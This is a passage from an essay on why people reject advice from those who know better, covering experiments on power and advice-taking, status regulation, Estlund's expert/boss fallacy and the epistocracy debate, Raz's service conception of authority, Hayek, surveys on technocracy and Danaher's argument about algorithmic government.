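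The later experiments varied the adviser's ability. In the second, 132 students guessed the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had or had not practised with feedback. In the third, 199 people guessed weights with advice from either an average performer or one in the top 5 per cent. The fourth used the same two kinds of adviser with 202 adults online. All 202 wrote about having power, and half expected to compete with the adviser in a later task while the other half expected to cooperate. The table shows how often people ignored the advice completely.

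| Person receiving the advice | Less able adviser | More able adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, recalled having power | 68% | 76% |
| Experiment 2, recalled lacking power | 23% | 9% |
| Experiment 3, recalled having power | 53% | 56% |
| Experiment 3, recalled lacking power | 31% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, expected to compete | 37% | 39% |
| Experiment 4, expected to cooperate | 36% | 15% |

People who had recalled lacking power listened more to the better adviser. Those who had recalled having power made almost no distinction between advisers, unless they expected to cooperate. In the third experiment, this second group also reported feeling more competitive than the others when the adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. Tost and colleagues conclude that powerful people see an expert's advice as a challenge to their standing, become more confident in response and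 then discount the advice.

A simpler explanation is that power makes people sure of themselves, whoever the adviser is. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), argues for something close to this. In one of its studies, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. This comes closer to studying real power than asking people to write about a memory of having it. Confidence alone could produce some of the pattern in the table, because people who ignore nearly all advice have little room to ignore a beginner's more than an expert's. It explains the fourth experiment less well, because everybody there had recalled having power and only the prospect of working with the expert made them listen. Even so, some may have listened because they wanted to get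 along with a future partner.

The evidence that power changed how people responded to the adviser's ability fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the second experiment (p = 0.056) but was clearer in the third.

Independent researchers should also repeat these experiments before anyone relies heavily on them, because Francesca Gino worked on them. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The Harvard Crimson reports that an 18-month investigation by the business school had found that she committed academic misconduct. Gino has denied falsifying data and sued the university. This paper is not among the four in which the blog Data Colada alleged fraud. The study by See and colleagues, in which Gino had no part, supports the finding that power makes people take less advice,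 but it does not show whether they are protecting their rank.

Advisers may also have status motives. In *Advice Giving*, which Gino also co-authored, Schaerer, Tost and colleagues (2018) found that giving advice made people feel more powerful and that people who wanted power were more inclined to give it. So someone who sees unrequested advice as a bid for influence may sometimes be right.

### Yudkowsky on status regulation

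In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when an individual can expect to do better than experts and institutions, the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a broader account that he calls status regulation. Not everyone can be at the top, so people get angry when somebody claims more status than they think that person has, and they respond with what he calls a slapdown. Yudkowsky expects slapdowns to be hard to argue with, because otherwise anyone who talked well could rise to the top. That would explain why the listeners Adeimantus describes could lose every step of the argument to Socrates and still refuse to put philosophers in charge.

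Yudkowsky thinks the feeling also applies to plans. Someone with little status who announces an ambitious project offends people before achieving anything, because they think a person needs a certain rank before trying for a higher one. People can also protect their rank by denying that anybody could do better. A man who drops three juggling balls can decide that juggling three is impossible, rather than admit that he juggles badly, and smile at those who keep trying. Plato's sailors similarly insist that nobody can teach navigation, which lets them deny that the navigator has a skill they lack.

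The evidence for this account is thin. Yudkowsky relies on an evolutionary argument and on his own conversations, and he says he does not feel the emotion himself. He also points out that people often accuse others of overconfidence for attempting too much but rarely of underconfidence for attempting too little, even though both are errors. Status regulation would explain the difference, but so would overconfidence being more common or doing more harm to other people. Feather found support for the idea that people resent high rank, but did not test whether someone needs status before others will let them seek more.

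### How the status and coalition explanations differ

The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, because someone who claims to be superior may later try to take charge. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases where a person claims to be superior but has no prospect of control, or gains control without claiming to be superior.

| | Control is at stake | No control is at stake |
|---|---|---|
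| The person claims to be superior | Both predict resistance | Only status predicts resistance |
| The person makes no such claim | Only coalition politics predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

Feather's students and the people who ignored an expert's estimates belong in the top right. They had nothing to fear from the person they resented or ignored, so the status explanation fits them better, unless confidence or ideas about fairness account for the results. The ruling groups modelled by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin belong in the bottom left. Three, Four and Five would throw out Ten however modest he was, because his strength is what matters to them. The puzzle groups studied by Trouche and colleagues belong in the bottom right. When a member showed the others why an answer was correct, they adopted the answer, and she was not asking them to accept her as a superior or obey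 her.

Tomazo's reasoning implies that resentment of superiority could also be an early warning against domination. If people who cut down boasters early were less likely to end up under a tyrant, they might have evolved to dislike boasting even when the boaster is harmless. Coalition politics would then explain why people have this resentment, though status would still explain when they feel it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some groups that their best performer will decide everyone's pay and others that the performer will decide nothing, then having the performer boast in half of each set of groups.

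The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If status is the obstacle, a better reasoner can get round it with tact, for example by asking questions until the others reach the answer themselves, or by letting the boss take the credit. The !Kung hunter who says he has killed something tiny is using this kind of tact. Tact will not reassure people who fear losing control, and it should worry them if it helps someone gain control without their noticing. For them, limits on what the better reasoner can decide would be a better remedy.

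### An adviser with no human rank

If the status explanation is right, people should find it easier to take advice from an almanac or a chess program than from an equally accurate colleague, because almanacs and programs have no social rank. But using one can still lower a person's standing among other people. A doctor who checks a program in front of a patient, for example, may worry about seeming less expert than a colleague who doesn't need to. People might also start to treat a program as a rival if it talks like a person, or resent whoever owns it.

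There is some evidence that people accept such advice more readily. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people advice on guessing someone's weight from a photograph, a task much like the one Tost and colleagues used. People relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. That fits the status explanation, but they may also have assumed that algorithms are more accurate. Professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. They had more professional pride to protect, but also more reason to trust their own judgement.

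If the coalition explanation is right, people's resistance to an adviser depends on what it controls, whether or not it has rank. They would willingly consult a chess program, which controls nothing outside the game, but resist a system that sets their wages, even if it explained its decisions politely. They would also ask who controls the system, because a manager who owns the only reliable adviser gains power over everyone who needs it.

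### Whether a refusal from pride is a mistake

Even if people reject an adviser's judgement because they cannot bear to be outranked, they may still have good reason to reject it, so the adviser can't use the status explanation to win the argument. A captain who out of vanity refuses to hand over the helm makes the right decision if the navigator is biased enough to do worse than a guess. An investor who can't beat the stock market may enjoy telling everyone else that they can't either, and may well be right about most of them. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief true or false only by how someone came to hold it.

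Knowing why someone refused advice helps us judge how much the refusal counts as evidence against it. In the third experiment by Tost and colleagues, people who had recalled lacking power ignored average advisers 4.6 times as often as expert ones (31.0 per cent against 6.7). An onlooker who knew nothing else about an adviser could therefore learn a lot from their refusal about whether the adviser was an expert. People who had recalled having power ignored both kinds about equally often (53.3 per cent against 56.0), so an onlooker could learn almost nothing about the adviser from their refusals. A proud person's refusal is therefore poor evidence that the advice is bad, but it is not evidence that the advice is good. The onlooker has to examine the advice itself. Tost and colleagues could tell that ignoring accurate estimates was a mistake because they knew what the people in the photographs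 weighed.

People can also benefit from refusing a correction even when they are wrong about the facts. If the surgeon's colleagues stop listening to him whenever a nurse corrects him, he loses influence over later decisions, including some he is right about. That gives him a reason to protect his standing, but it hardly justifies giving a patient the wrong dose.

Someone who gives advice because he wants power may still give excellent advice, and people who can check it don't need to ask why he gave it.

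## Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

The surgeon who brushed off the nurse was wrong about the dose, but it does not follow that she had a right to give him orders. On its normative reading, the taunt means that being smarter does not give anyone that right.

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should rule.
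4. Therefore, the people who know the answers better should rule.

The conclusion is a case for epistocracy, government that distributes political power according to knowledge. Estlund coined the word in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), from the Greek for knowledge. Rule by Plato's philosophers would be an extreme epistocracy. A mild one might give every adult one vote and graduates two.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that politics has right answers and that some people know them better than others. Defenders of democracy who dislike the conclusion that those people should rule often deny one of these premises. But hardly anyone believes that nothing is ever unjust, and if discriminating against women is unjust, then the claim that it is unjust is true. Anyone who thinks that some of their fellow citizens have terrible political opinions also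 believes that some people know better than others. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that without these two premises it is hard to make sense of criticising a politician or choosing between candidates.

Estlund rejects the premise that those who know better should rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People who argue that experts should rule usually leave this premise unstated and infer authority directly from knowledge, which is the expert/boss fallacy. Stating the premise makes their argument valid, but they must then defend the premise.

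The idea that knowing better gives a right to rule seems natural because we think of doctors, and nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a heart attack. Estlund replies that a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, and that most people have never consented to their government. Without your consent, even a nutritionist who knows exactly what you should eat has no right to lock your fridge.

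In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund suggests that the missing principle might be that whoever knows best what the law should be may make and enforce it. Under that principle, Catholics may rule everyone else if they are correct about God and morality, and we could find out whether they have that right only by settling whether Catholicism is true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to settle that question. Estlund thinks the principle is no more plausible when applied to economists.

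"Should rule" also has two meanings, which Viehoff separates. It may mean that people have a duty to obey someone because she knows better, or that offices should go to people who know better, while the duty to obey whoever holds the office comes from something else. A voter who picks the abler candidate for mayor is not committing the expert/boss fallacy, because the winner's authority comes from the office and the election, and the less able candidate would have the same authority if he won.

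### What everyone could accept

Estlund also proposes a test for political authority, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The authority must be justifiable in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. A person's claim to know best usually fails this test, because other people can reasonably doubt it.

Estlund includes the word "qualified" so that not every objection counts as a veto. Someone may object to a constitution because it doesn't make him king, or because he believes his race should rule the others. Estlund thinks such objections have no moral weight, and he disqualifies views that are crazy or vicious. But he does not disqualify a view merely for being mistaken. Even if the Pope communicates directly with God, atheists are not crazy to doubt it, so Catholic doctrine can't justify forcing them to obey. Estlund gives no complete list of what disqualifies a view, and much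 of the later dispute is about which views should be disqualified.

He also has to explain how democracy could pass. He argues that it needs some tendency to reach good decisions, though not the best record of any possible method. Fairness is not enough, because tossing a coin between two policies would also give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. People expect more from a vote than from a coin toss because they expect voters to show at least some intelligence.

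Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way to jury verdicts. A properly conducted trial produces a verdict that binds people even when it is wrong. A jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent may not release him, and a neighbour who believes that an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him. The verdict would not have this force if juries did no better than chance. Estlund also accepts that some laws are too unjust to obey.

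This still leaves out consent, which almost nobody has given to the state. Estlund answers with what he calls normative consent. If it would be morally wrong to refuse an authority when offered the chance to accept it, you are under that authority just as if you had accepted. He argues that it would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system where there was no criminal justice, and that it would also be wrong to refuse democracy.

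### Extra votes for the educated

Estlund tests his view against a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted everyone to have at least one vote and the better educated to have more. This is harder to reject than Plato's scheme. Aristotle had objected to rule by a few wise people because they would decide even better together with others, much as several top students working together on a test would outscore the best of them. He made an exception for a person so far ahead that others had nothing to add. That person ought to rule, and it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority over him. Mill's proposal meets Aristotle's objection because everybody takes part, but it still gives more weight to those who know more. A degree is also easier to check than wisdom.

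Estlund thinks it would be unreasonable to deny that a more educated population would tend to govern itself better. But he argues that this doesn't justify giving the educated part of a population more votes, because that part may differ from the rest in other ways. If the people who sought education were also more racist than average, their racism might do more harm than their education did good. He calls this the demographic objection. One of his examples is the literacy tests that once kept poor black citizens in the American South from voting. Even if literacy makes people better voters, a literate electorate that excludes the main victims of an injustice may be worse at judging that injustice.

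A defender of Mill could correct the sample by giving extra votes only to a group of educated people with the same mix of races, classes and sexes as the whole population. Estlund replies that the group might still be unrepresentative in religion. Religion can be corrected for too, but the group might also contain too many racists, which would be very hard to check. It might also have a damaging feature that nobody would know to correct for. For example, Estlund imagines that highly educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than others and so govern as irrational puritans.

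He argues that, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, a person can suspect such a bias without being crazy or vicious. He does not claim that the bias exists, but under his test such a suspicion is enough to block the argument for extra votes.

This standard is very easy for an objection to meet. An unknown feature could just as easily make the educated better rulers than they seem as worse, so the mere possibility of one gives no reason to expect the harm to outweigh the known benefit. Estlund does have historical support, since the biases that people later discovered in ruling groups have often favoured those groups. But this evidence is about actual rulers, and it would count for less against a group with a good record in office.

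Estlund accepts that if nobody may claim extra power by claiming better judgement, then even victims of injustice can't claim it by saying they understand injustice best, since suffering may also have distorted their views. He doesn't use the argument to defend equal votes. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among democratic theorists combines two objections to epistocracy: people reasonably disagree about who knows best, and those who do know best may be biased.

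### Whether numbers are a better claim than knowledge

Caplan thinks Estlund is asking the wrong side to justify itself. In *The Bossy Majority*, published in Cato Unbound, he points out that majorities also boss people around. Voters who impose a tariff make consumers pay more for foreign goods, and a panel of economists that struck it down would free those consumers from interference. He argues that if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it is even more arrogant to give them when you don't.

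In *On Bosses*, published in Cato Unbound, Estlund agrees that majorities are bosses. He says that "what makes you boss?" can have a good answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. It would not justify rule by economists, the Pope or his own mother, even if they did know best. Caplan responds, also in Cato Unbound, that "because I know best" is still a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

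Caplan has a strong case against those two answers, because being numerous doesn't qualify a group to rule. But his comparison doesn't address Estlund's answer, which doesn't rely on numbers. Estlund says that a vote after public discussion does better than chance, that everyone with a qualified point of view can see this, and that it would be wrong to refuse such an arrangement.

Caplan's other objection is more serious. He regards the average American's views on economics as "at least moderately crazy and vicious", and asks how wrong a majority can be before Estlund disqualifies it. Judging views by their popularity would make the defence of democracy circular, and Estlund does not do that. But he has not said what separates disqualified views from merely mistaken ones either. Until someone does, Caplan can disqualify most voters and Estlund can refuse to, without either having shown the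 other to be wrong.

### A right not to be ruled by the incompetent

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, tries to argue for epistocracy without saying that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He starts with three juries. One convicts the defendant while ignoring the evidence, another because its members believe bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan thinks none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if it happens to be correct and even if the same jury judged all its other cases well. He compares the juries to a doctor who chooses a patient's medicine by reading a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient by taking such a risk, even if the soup spells out the right drug.

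From this he draws the general principle that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects greatly, by force and as a result of incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Governments do all of these things, and voters choose governments. Each voter therefore has power over other people as well as himself. In a democracy with *n* voters, each has 1/*n* of the power, and Brennan asks what entitles another voter to that share of power over him. He concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they may vote.

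Brennan reverses Estlund's question. He agrees that experts have no right to power merely because they know more, but says his argument relies instead on the idea that incompetence is a reason not to give someone authority over others. Caplan quotes this explanation with approval in the post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

However, taking the vote away from some people gives the rest more power. If a town of 100 voters excludes 30 of them, each of the other 70 goes from 1/100 of the power to 1/70, an increase of 43 per cent, and the 30 now live under rules that only others can change. The incompetence of the 30 would explain why they lost power, but the town still needs a reason to give more to the 70. The demographic objection applies here too, since the test of competence may select for something else. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the acceptability test,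 but he claims that restricted voting, though also unjust, would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

The analogy with juries also has practical limits. A judge can replace a biased juror, usually with little trouble for either person. A state would have to test millions of people, and the politicians who wrote the test would have a stake in who passed. Brennan's basic complaint is still hard to dismiss. People do have some claim against reckless use of power over them, and the fact that everyone had a vote is not a full answer to someone whom a reckless majority has ruined.

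Even if Brennan is right, his principle only requires a minimum level of competence. American courts choose potential jurors at random and dismiss the unfit, but they don't give the cleverest juror extra votes. A genius and an attentive person of ordinary ability would both pass, so the principle supports excluding some people but doesn't give the most intelligent a right to rule the rest.

### Whether democracy fails the same test

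Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), argues that the demographic objection proves too much. He proposes that an objection to a form of government is unsound if it would also rule out every other plausible form. He then argues that the demographic objection applies to democracy too.

Mulligan grants that large groups can be wise. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, if each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the right one of two options, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In Mulligan's example, a group of more than 2,633 voters who are each right 52 per cent of the time does better than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. But people could reasonably believe that voters share biases that outweigh this advantage. Mulligan cites Caplan's research, in which the American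 public was more hostile than economists to markets, foreigners and labour-saving, and more pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies which found that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. There is more evidence for these biases than for the hidden ones that Estlund imagines.

This is less of a problem for Estlund than it may seem, because he does not rely on Condorcet's theorem. He thinks the theorem can't support democracy, partly because real voters may be worse than chance. He needs only the claim that democracy does better than a coin flip, which would be false only if voters' biases were bad enough to cancel everything useful they know. Yet Estlund says that a person could "easily" be dumber than a coin flip, for example in a systematically racist society. If so, it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable for a citizen to doubt that democracy beats chance, but reasonable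 to suspect graduates of an unspecified bias.

Estlund had already given another answer, which Mulligan quotes, in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). An outvoted citizen may win the next vote, but unequal suffrage puts some people formally and permanently under the rule of others. Estlund thinks this additional relation of rule needs its own justification, and that if nobody can supply one, the default is to do without it.

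Mulligan replies that citizens are already subject to police officers and officials they did not elect, and that if all rule over others needs a justification, the default should be no government. His comparison with officials is weak, since voters can change the laws that give officials their powers. His point about the default is stronger. Estlund can answer it only by showing that democracy has a justification everyone could accept, which returns him to the question of whether democracy does better than chance. Mill's scheme also weakens the word "permanently", since Mill meant the extra votes to be open to anyone who could show that they met the conditions.

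Mulligan thinks the standard of reasonableness is too lax and that an objection should need at least some evidence, though he does not conclude that democracy is illegitimate. On Estlund's standard, no amount of evidence could clear a group of suspicion, since the group might always have a fault that nobody has thought of. This is a good criticism of the demographic objection in its vaguest form. But inferring authority from expertise would still be the expert/boss fallacy, because knowing more would not amount to a right to rule even if everyone agreed about who knew more.

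### When worse judges get better results

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, agrees with Estlund that those who know better need not be the ones who should rule, but for a different reason. He argues that disagreement about who the experts are does not block every kind of epistocracy, and that Estlund has considered too few kinds. His own reason is that the options available may depend on how decisions are made. People who choose badly from a good set of options can end up better off than experts who choose perfectly from a poor one.

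Suppose a town is running out of water. Its engineers know more about water than the residents do, but the best plan they could impose would save 20 per cent, because residents cheat on rules they had no part in making. Residents would keep to a plan chosen at a town meeting. The best such plan would save 40 per cent, but the meeting picks the second best, which saves 30. The town still saves more than it would have with the engineers in charge, even though they would have made no mistake.

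This explanation needs no theory of which objections are reasonable. It is also more modest than Estlund's, as Lippert-Rasmussen says. It gives no reason to keep the decision with the meeting if residents would follow the engineers' plan just as faithfully, or if the engineers could impose it by force without any drawbacks. In those cases, Estlund would still ask what gave the engineers the right to rule.

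### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. It does this by helping them act, better than they could by themselves, on reasons they already have, such as reasons to keep their children safe or to pay a fair share of common costs.

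Raz's central condition for legitimate authority is what he calls the normal justification thesis. As *The Service Conception* explains it, an authority's commands meet this condition when a person would conform better to the reasons she already has if she intends to be guided by them than if she does not. It must also be more important to act correctly on the matter than to decide for oneself, which is why an excellent judge of character has no right to choose your husband. Finally, people must be able to know that the authority meets these conditions.

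If all this is true, the authority's order replaces the person's own view of what to do, and she does not treat it as just one more opinion to weigh. A traveller who hires a good mountain guide and then weighs every instruction against her own hunches loses most of the benefit of having one.

Raz's account therefore gives knowledge more weight than Estlund's does, but because it can help the person who obeys, not because the person who knows deserves a prize. Viehoff asks why respect for an expert should take the form of obedience, when we could listen carefully to her or give her a trophy. On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. A pharmacist's instructions about a drug may bind a patient who knows nothing about it but not another pharmacist who knows just as much.

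Critics have also used the taunt against Raz. Himma (2007) titled an article on Raz's normal justification thesis *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis fails to capture when a democratic government is legitimate.

### A navigator and a reasonable doubter

Suppose a ship will be at sea for a year and nobody chose a captain before it sailed. One passenger is a navigator who has kept a public log of 200 decisions about the course, of which 190 were right. Another passenger would have been right about 120 of them. He has read the log and admits she has done well, but he suspects that navigators with her training share some blind spot that will matter in the waters ahead, though he can't say what it is. There is no such blind spot, and the log contains enough evidence for him to see that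 he would do better to follow her. She orders everyone to help sail north. He thinks they should go south and refuses to haul the ropes.

On Raz's account, he has a duty to haul them. If he follows her, he will be right about 95 per cent of the time instead of 60, and he can work this out from the log. In choosing a course, unlike in choosing a husband, deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. He has the duty even though he mistakenly doubts her, because Raz requires only that he could have recognised her reliability.

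On Estlund's account, the navigator's record gives her no right to command the doubter, and still less to lock him up for refusing. Estlund would not disqualify his sort of suspicion, so he does not have to accept "she knows best" as a justification. The ship could still have a legitimate commander if the passengers discussed the course and voted, provided that everyone with a qualified point of view could see that this was better than drawing lots and that it would be wrong to refuse. The vote would then oblige the doubter to haul the ropes if the passengers put the navigator in charge, and oblige her to haul them if they chose to sail south, even though she knew that was a mistake.

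In Raz's view, the accuracy of that vote would not make it binding on her, since she is a better judge than the majority. It might still bind her because a ship goes nowhere unless everyone aboard works together.

Raz's and Estlund's accounts are closer in an emergency. Viehoff describes a doctor on a plane who cannot treat a heart attack himself but can tell another passenger what to do. Raz's reasoning gives the doctor authority, because the passenger already ought to help and will help better by following instructions. Estlund might well agree, because it would be wrong to refuse the doctor's directions. But he applies normative consent only to authority, not to coercion or invasive acts. It could oblige a bystander to press on the patient's chest, but it would not let the doctor operate on a conscious patient who refused.

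### If the adviser were always right

Suppose the navigator never makes a mistake. On Raz's account, everyone who is sometimes wrong could then do better by obeying her, provided they could tell that she was the one to obey. Viehoff shows that this condition is demanding, because following an expert helps only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question.

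Imagine someone who gets 70 per cent of questions right alone and has to choose between an adviser who is always right and an impostor who is always wrong. Deferring helps only if the chance of picking the real adviser is above 70 per cent. If the impostor is right 40 per cent of the time, anything above an even chance is enough. In general, if *p* is the person's own accuracy, *r* the impostor's and *q* the chance of picking the real adviser, deferring helps when

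*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* > *p*.

A long log makes *q* high for navigation, because everyone can see whether the ship reaches port. Government is different because it also has to decide what is fair and which aims are worth pursuing. A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car, but Viehoff notes that people can check someone's moral judgements only against their own. If a slaveholder tested a morally infallible adviser by asking whether slavery was just, the adviser would say no and the slaveholder would mark the answer wrong. The people who most needed the adviser would therefore be among the worst at recognising that its judgements were right.

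Viehoff allows that if you often disagree with someone at first and come to agree with her after thinking it over, you have a reason to defer to her when there is no time to think. But political authority has to cover nearly everybody, and people with different moral views will come to agree with different advisers. They could all follow a custom of obeying whoever held a certain seal, without being told that its holder was wise. That would work only as long as the right person held the seal. Others would want it for the power it brought, and people who didn't know why they were obeying it would not notice when it changed hands. Viehoff concludes that expertise is very unlikely to justify general political authority in a society with many moral outlooks, even if it can justify authority over particular people and subjects.

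Estlund sets a different requirement. To rule because of what it knows, an adviser needs a claim that nobody with a qualified point of view could reject, and more accuracy does not help it meet that requirement. Even if an infallible adviser knew that a properly conducted jury had convicted an innocent person, on his account it would normally have no right to free the prisoner. If the suspicion that an adviser has unknown faults always counts as qualified, no record of accuracy will be long enough to overcome it. But if Mulligan is right that an objection needs some evidence, a public record could eventually make that suspicion unreasonable, at least on questions where people can check the answers.

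People could also give the adviser an office by a vote or some other procedure that everyone could accept, and its authority would then come from the procedure. Or they could keep every decision for themselves, ask the adviser each time and always vote as it recommends. Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best would not apply here, since people could still vote against its advice. The adviser would have real authority without formal authority, like the trusted official whose papers the minister signs.

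## The objection in disputes over rule by experts and by AI

Governments already leave many decisions to people chosen for their knowledge. Central bankers set interest rates, and medicines agencies decide which drugs a pharmacy may sell. Opponents of technocracy, or government by technical experts, object that knowing better does not make these people anyone's boss. Some also object that the experts don't know better, because other people have much of the knowledge they would need.

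### Knowledge that experts do not have

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this second objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. Hayek accepts that a country might pick the right experts, but he says this would solve only a small part of the problem. Besides the general rules of science, planners need "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and society can use it only if they make, or help make, the decisions that depend on it.

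Suppose the daily demand at a thousand bakeries follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20. An official who knows these figures exactly, but knows nothing about any particular bakery, tells them all to bake 100. Each will be off by about 16 loaves on average. But each baker knows things about her own demand that the official doesn't, such as that there is a wedding across the street. If the bakers make their own guesses, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10, they will be off by about 8 loaves on average. That is half the official's error, even if the official is a much better economist than any of them.

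Bakers also need to respond to events far away, such as a failed harvest. Hayek thought prices gave them enough information to do so. In his example, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so people all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

This argument favours leaving decisions to the people on the spot. It gives no reason to prefer voters to experts, since a parliament knows as little about one bakery as a ministry does. It also doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as how much mercury a factory may release into a river. The argument is weaker against AI than it was against the planners of 1945, because a computer system could read every bakery's sales each evening. But the system would still lack whatever nobody had written down, and people might send it false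 figures if they gained from it.

### How much the public wants expert government

Surveys suggest that many people would like experts to have more power, although the British politician Michael Gove said in 2016 that people in his country had had enough of experts. *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, used a 1998 survey of 1,266 Americans in which 31 per cent agreed that government would run better if decisions were left to "nonelected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people". Almost the same share, 32 per cent, said this of successful business people.

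Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that people chiefly wanted decision-makers who gained nothing from their decisions. Many of the people they studied had little wish to take part in politics, but wanted to be able to step in if those in charge began to serve themselves. On this reading, experts appeal to the public less because they are clever than because they seem disinterested. The captain deciding whether to let a biased navigator steer has the same concern about whose interests will be served.

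In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about several ways of governing, including one in which experts, rather than elected officials, "make decisions according to what they think is best for the country". In the median country, 49 per cent thought this would be a good way to govern and 46 per cent thought it would be bad. Support for representative democracy was higher, at 78 per cent. In a country with exactly those figures, at least 27 per cent of people must approve of both, so someone who likes expert government does not necessarily want to abolish elections.

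Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani answered Gove in the title of *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022), a study of nine European democracies. They defined technocratic attitudes as a combination of faith in expertise, a belief that an elite should lead, and a dislike of party politics. They found a distinct group of citizens who held all three. Like populists, these citizens distrust politicians, but populists want ordinary people to decide. A survey with questions only about experts can't distinguish people who admire experts from people who are fed up with politicians.

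### Experts with a narrow mandate

Most real expert bodies rule on one subject. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends giving such bodies the final say in fields that are not mainly political, such as medicine or climate science. They would issue binding orders as well as advice. People disagree about who has political wisdom, but doctors and climate scientists have standards for judging one another that outsiders mostly accept. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, people blamed the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans for being slow to declare an emergency. Jeffrey imagines merging the American weather service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so that a finding by the forecasters would trigger emergency powers automatically.

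In Jeffrey's scheme, an institution's authority comes from its expertise, and its orders would bind people even if no elected official approved them. Taken alone, that is the expert/boss fallacy. But she also argues that these institutions would be legitimate because they would interfere with people only for good scientific reasons and never arbitrarily.

But science can't supply all the reasons. A climate scientist can calculate how much a tax on flights would reduce emissions, but not whether this matters more than reducing poverty. Jeffrey therefore proposes that expert bodies give people more than one way to comply, depending on what they value. She tests the idea on the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when many Liberians ignored health rules that conflicted with their burial customs. An order might tell people to evacuate if they trusted modern medicine, or to pay towards other people's evacuation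 if they preferred traditional healing. Jeffrey thinks that this would still be unfair to a religious minority, some of whom could not pay, and that such groups need further guarantees. The choice also does little to protect the neighbours of an infectious person who stays behind.

Some decisions can't come with options. A country with one currency has one official interest rate, and people who care more about jobs than prices can't pick a different one. Parliament dealt with this problem another way in the Bank of England Act 1998, which gave a committee of nine at the Bank the power to set interest rates. The government sets the committee's target, currently 2 per cent inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders about interest rates,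 but these lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Parliament can also repeal the Act.

By Jeffrey's definition, the Bank is not an epistocratic institution, because elected politicians gave it its power. The Bank can give the same reason in answer to Estlund's question "what makes you boss?", without mentioning how much its economists know. Its mandate survived a bad failure, when inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The governor wrote his letters and politicians complained, but Parliament left the Act in place. This would not have satisfied Hayek, who proposed in *Denationalisation of Money* (1976) to end the government's monopoly on money and let private currencies compete.

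Conditions like these work best where failure is easy to see. Anyone who buys groceries notices 11 per cent inflation, but a body that decided which prisoners to release or which families to investigate could do badly for years before the public found out.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher extended the dispute to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He starts from Estlund's discussion of epistocracy and argues roughly as follows.

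1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms whose workings people can't follow.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions improve.

Danaher separates this from the complaint that companies and governments collect data in secret. Publishing what data a system uses would answer that complaint, but people might still be unable to follow how the system reached its decision from that data. He considers resisting such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for example by having people review their decisions. He doubts that either would fully work, partly because a reviewer who can't follow the system's reasoning is a weak safeguard.

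Understanding the reasons for a decision also has practical value, because it helps people get mistakes corrected. Suppose officials decide 10,000 benefit claims and get 1,000 wrong. Their letters give reasons, so claimants can point out mistakes, and appeals correct 900 of them. An algorithm deciding the same claims gets only 200 wrong, but its letters give no reasons and none of its mistakes are corrected. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes but leaves 200 people with the wrong decision, twice as many as the officials do.

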